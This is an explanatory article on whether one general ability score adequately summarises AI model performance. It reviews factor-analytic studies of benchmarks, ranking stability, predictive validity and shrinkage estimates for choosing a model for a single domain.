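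Psychologists have argued for more than a century over whether one score can summarise a person's ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric *g*, the first component of a set of test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the scores to correlate. Psychometric *g* can exist without psychological *g*, for example if each test draws on many small skills and different tests share some of them.

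A developer could test the deep explanation against the contingent one by training a model on more coding data and changing nothing else. If its mathematics also improves, that supports the deep explanation, whereas improvement in coding alone supports the contingent one. Epoch AI suggests another test, checking whether scores on an unusual new benchmark follow the general component. This is hard for outsiders, who don't know what data a model was trained on and so can't tell which tasks are unusual for it.

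Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger but still inconclusive evidence, since such training might also improve other skills.

Changes in the first component over time might also suggest that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, Krakauer finds that its share of the variance fell from 92% for eight models released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for four models released from September 2024 onward. But with only four models, the first component's share would average a little over 60% even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. The later figure therefore can't show whether a general factor remains, and Krakauer acknowledges that the two-factor structure is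 unconfirmed.

*ADELE technical blog* points out that different studies have reported one, two or three factors, and attributes the variation partly to the changing population of models.

### What 4,000 open models show

With more models and item-level results, researchers can compare different structures directly. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six benchmarks. The models answered questions rather than working as agents, and many are variants of a few base models.

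The structure they prefer is called a bifactor model. It gives every model a general ability, *g*, and a separate ability for each benchmark. The chance of passing item j of benchmark k is

σ(aⱼ₀g + aⱼₖsₖ − bⱼ),

where sₖ is the ability specific to the benchmark, bⱼ is the item's difficulty, and the two a's determine how strongly the item depends on each ability. The specific abilities are what remains after accounting for *g*, so they correspond to specialization if each benchmark counts as a domain.

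The table compares three of the six structures they tested. Misfit is how far a structure is from reproducing the correlations between items, so lower is better. Held-out accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Held-out accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
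| Six unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| General ability plus six specific abilities | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A single general ability predicts results fairly well, but adding specific abilities improves both measures. The general ability is needed to explain why benchmarks correlate, though six unrelated abilities predict single answers equally well. The data therefore support a strong general factor, but it doesn't fully describe an agent's ability.

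The benchmark labels only partly capture the patterns that a single score misses. Some of the more flexible structures still fitted well after the researchers assigned items to benchmarks at random.

Model size and training affect the general and specific abilities differently. A tenfold increase in parameters raises *g* by an estimated 1.05 units. It raises the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, by 0.52 and changes the other five specific abilities by no more than 0.13. Use of a chat template, a sign of training on instructions, is associated with an increase of 1.82 in the ability specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions. It is also associated with a decrease of 1.03 in the ability specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, although that estimate is much less stable.

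The size result fits the deep explanation, and the training result fits the contingent one. But neither result comes from an experiment, and developers who can afford larger models may also use better data for everything.

The choice between *g* and an ordinary average matters most at the top of the leaderboard. The two rankings correlate at rho = 0.86, and they share about 90% of the models in their top tenth. But only one model is in the top 1% of both. If scores were normally distributed with the same overall correlation, the rankings would share nearly half of their top 1%.

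*AI Cartography* interprets this as sensitivity to noise. Specialization could also explain part of it, because the ordinary average includes specific abilities that *g* leaves out. A model could enter the top 1% because it is unusually good at following instructions or because its developer tuned it to a particular benchmark. Both rankings separate strong models from weak ones well, but someone choosing among the best models therefore needs other evidence too.

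### Stable totals, moving parts

A total can be stable even when the results that make it up are not. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *LivingArena*, had ten models write questions for one another. Three other models checked each question before the opponent saw it, and contestants earned points both for good questions and for correct answers. In one tournament, the models chose which of six domains to ask about. In another set of tournaments, every domain counted equally. The two overall rankings have a rho of 0.976, although the rankings within domains vary widely:

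| Model | Overall, equal domains | Quantitative | Code | Science | Humanities | Language | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Models answered 98.3% of the humanities questions correctly, so the domain barely separates them, and GPT-5.2's first place there is weak evidence of specialization. Correlations calculated from the published ranks of all ten models average 0.18 between humanities and the other five domains, and 0.80 among those five. Most of the variation in ranks across domains therefore comes from humanities, which distinguishes the models least.

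A stable total doesn't rule out specialization. In *LivingArena*, the correlation between domains averages 0.59 over all 15 pairs. By the Spearman-Brown formula, totals from two separate sets of six such domains would correlate at about 0.90. The two tournaments used the same six domains, which raises the correlation between their totals further.

Chen and colleagues also report that when a questioner returned to a domain where its opponent had failed in earlier games, the opponent failed 31.4% of the time, compared with 7.1% in domains without an earlier failure. They interpret this as a sign of persistent weaknesses specific to each model. However, two of the ten models fail about a third of all questions, and most of the others fail far fewer. Those two would account for most of the earlier failures even if each model's failure rate were the same in every domain. Under that assumption,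 a rough calculation from the models' overall accuracies gives failure rates of 23% in domains with an earlier failure and 8% in those without. Differences in difficulty between domains would widen this gap further, so most of the reported gap probably isn't due to specialization.

Agent benchmarks show the same stability on a finer scale. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) covers eight of them. In one, Online-Mind2Web, the average correlation between the results on two tasks is only 0.03 across agents, so performance on one task barely predicts which agent will do better on another. But by the Spearman-Brown formula, the total score on 300 such tasks has a reliability of 0.90.

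Ndzomga used this property to make evaluation cheaper by predicting agents' full results from a subset of tasks. With the best task-selection method for each benchmark, the average rho between predicted and actual rankings was 0.90 to 0.96 across five kinds of test. Predictions of scores were less reliable. Their R², the share of variation in scores that the predictions account for, was 0.90 when the test left out one agent at a time. It fell to 0.65 for agents with scaffolds missing from the training data, and to 0.54 when the test left out a random fifth of the agents.

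Predictions can rank agents correctly and still get their scores wrong. Suppose agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and every prediction is off by 6.8 points in the same direction. The ranking is perfect, but R² is 1 − 6.8²/10² = 0.54. This could happen if a new scaffold made a benchmark easier for every agent.

That can't fully explain the results, because R² is lowest for the random fifth, which involves no systematic change of scaffold. Seven of the eight benchmarks have between 13 and 38 agents, so a fifth is only about three to eight agents. If their scores happen to be similar, even small errors give a very low R². Choosing the best method for each benchmark after seeing the results also inflates the figures. Averaged over all methods, rho is 0.85 to 0.91.

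Ndzomga recommends testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserves the overall ranking. But it can also remove most of a domain that nearly every agent fails, including the few tasks on which a specialist would stand out, so a subset chosen to preserve the overall ranking is unsuitable for domain scores.

### Judging a ranking by what it predicts

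A stable ranking on old tasks is only useful if it also holds on new ones. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose judging rankings by predictive validity, the correlation between agents' ranks on the original tasks and their ranks on new ones. They suggest three tests, illustrated with a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment:

- Rank agents on some of the tasks and check the ranking on the rest.
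- Rank agents on all types of equipment except one and check the ranking on that one.
- Reword the tasks, rename the equipment or add irrelevant details, and check whether the ranking holds.

The second test is the most relevant to specialization. If the ranking of agents on chillers and compressors also holds for pumps, a buyer who needs an agent for pumps can rely on the total score.

The main evidence comes from a 149-team competition with a public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation. On the planning track, the public and hidden rankings of 20 teams had a rho of 0.69. On the execution track, rho was −0.13 for 13 teams, with an interval from about −0.64 to 0.45. Patel and colleagues rightly call the execution result only suggestive, given that interval. Ranks again transferred better than scores on the planning track, where the rankings broadly agreed but hidden scores averaged 11.3 points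 below public ones.

The paper specifies results that would refute its position, which few benchmark papers do. One such result is a correlation of 0.85 or more between rankings on old and new tasks in at least two of the three tests. But a correlation below 0.85 wouldn't necessarily support the position, because noise alone could lower it that far. In the planning track, the 20 teams had only eight different public scores, which limits how well any ranking could transfer. The observed correlation should be compared with the highest correlation that the reliability of the two scores would allow.

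Patel and colleagues also sketch a score for a single agent:

PV = α × (average score) − β × (spread of ranks over the tests) − γ × (interquartile range of task scores).

The formula is untested, and its weights have not yet been fitted. The last term, which penalises a wide interquartile range, would behave oddly with pass-or-fail tasks. An agent that passes 60% of them has a range of 1, the maximum, while one that passes 20% has a range of 0 and receives no penalty. The middle term penalises specialists, whose ranks vary between domains. That makes sense for a buyer with unpredictable work, but not for one who needs what the specialist does well.

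### How the decision changes the answer

Whether one score is enough depends on what someone wants to decide. One score works well for tracking overall progress, because differences between model generations are much larger than differences between domains. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index, a gap that would be hard to summarise with 41 separate benchmarks. The estimate depends on which benchmarks the index includes and whether developers have tuned their models to them.

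For choosing a model, the size of the overall lead matters. In the invented benchmark from the section on variance, models' advantages in a domain have a standard deviation of 5 points, so the difference between two models' advantages has a standard deviation of 5√2, or about 7 points. If these differences follow a normal distribution and we know the models' overall levels exactly, the chance that the model with the lower overall level is actually the better choice is:

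| Overall lead | For work in one domain | For work spread evenly over five domains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 39% | 26% |
| 5 points | 24% | 6% |
| 10 points | 8% | Less than 1% |

One score is therefore usually enough for mixed work unless the candidates are close. It is a poor guide for choosing between two similar models for a single domain, which buyers comparing the leading models often do. Real differences between domains may also be larger. The study of nine agent benchmarks in that section estimated a standard deviation of about 13 points for a model near 50%, which would mean that a model trailing by 10 points overall is still better on 29% of benchmarks.

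Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores on its general index despite being very capable in their field. Its *Domain-specific ECI* therefore adds separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. The scores can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering, because Epoch AI scales each domain's scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

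These domain scores have 90% intervals, calculated partly by resampling each model's benchmark results. A model needs results on only two benchmarks in a domain to receive a score. Resampling two results gives three possible combinations, so the interval for a model with only two is a poor guide to the uncertainty in its score.

### Pulling a domain score toward the total

For work in one domain, the best estimate usually combines the domain score with the total. The method is called shrinkage. We first predict the domain score from the model's overall level and the domain's shared difficulty, then add only part of the difference between the actual score and the prediction:

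estimate = prediction + reliability × (actual score − prediction).

Reliability here means the reliability of the domain profile. If it is 1, the estimate is the domain score, and if it is 0, the estimate depends only on the total. In between, the less reliable the profile, the closer the estimate is to the prediction from the total.

Suppose a buyer wants a model for coding. On the invented benchmark, models average 60% overall and 70% on coding, so a model's predicted coding score is 10 points above its overall level. Model A has an overall level of 65% and passes 26 of the 30 coding items. Model B has an overall level of 72% and passes 24. With 30 items per domain, the profile has a reliability of 0.35:

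| | Predicted coding score | Actual coding score | Difference | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75.0 | 86.7 | 11.7 | 75.0 + 0.35 × 11.7 = 79.1 |
| Model B | 82.0 | 80.0 | −2.0 | 82.0 − 0.35 × 2.0 = 81.3 |

B is the better choice for coding, even though A scored nearly 7 points higher on the coding items. A's score is more likely to be partly luck, because it is far above what A's overall level predicts. The chance that B is better at coding is still only about 65%, because each estimate has a standard error of 5 × √(1 − 0.35), or about 4 points.

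More items would change the decision. With 150 items per domain, the reliability is 0.73. If both models kept the same percentages, the estimates would be 83.5 for A and 80.5 for B, and A would have about a 79% chance of being the better choice.

Shrinkage also reduces the winner's curse, because it lowers the top score in a small domain most when that model's results on the rest of the benchmark don't suggest it should lead. For the model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155, a better estimate of the mathematics score is 157.5 if half the variation in such gaps is noise.

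The method relies on an estimate of how much models really specialise, and a dozen models give only a rough estimate. It also treats every model as a typical member of the group, so it underestimates true specialists. If a developer says it trained a model specifically for coding, a buyer has reason to shrink that model's coding score less. Running more coding items on the two or three leading candidates is even better and costs far less than enlarging the whole benchmark.
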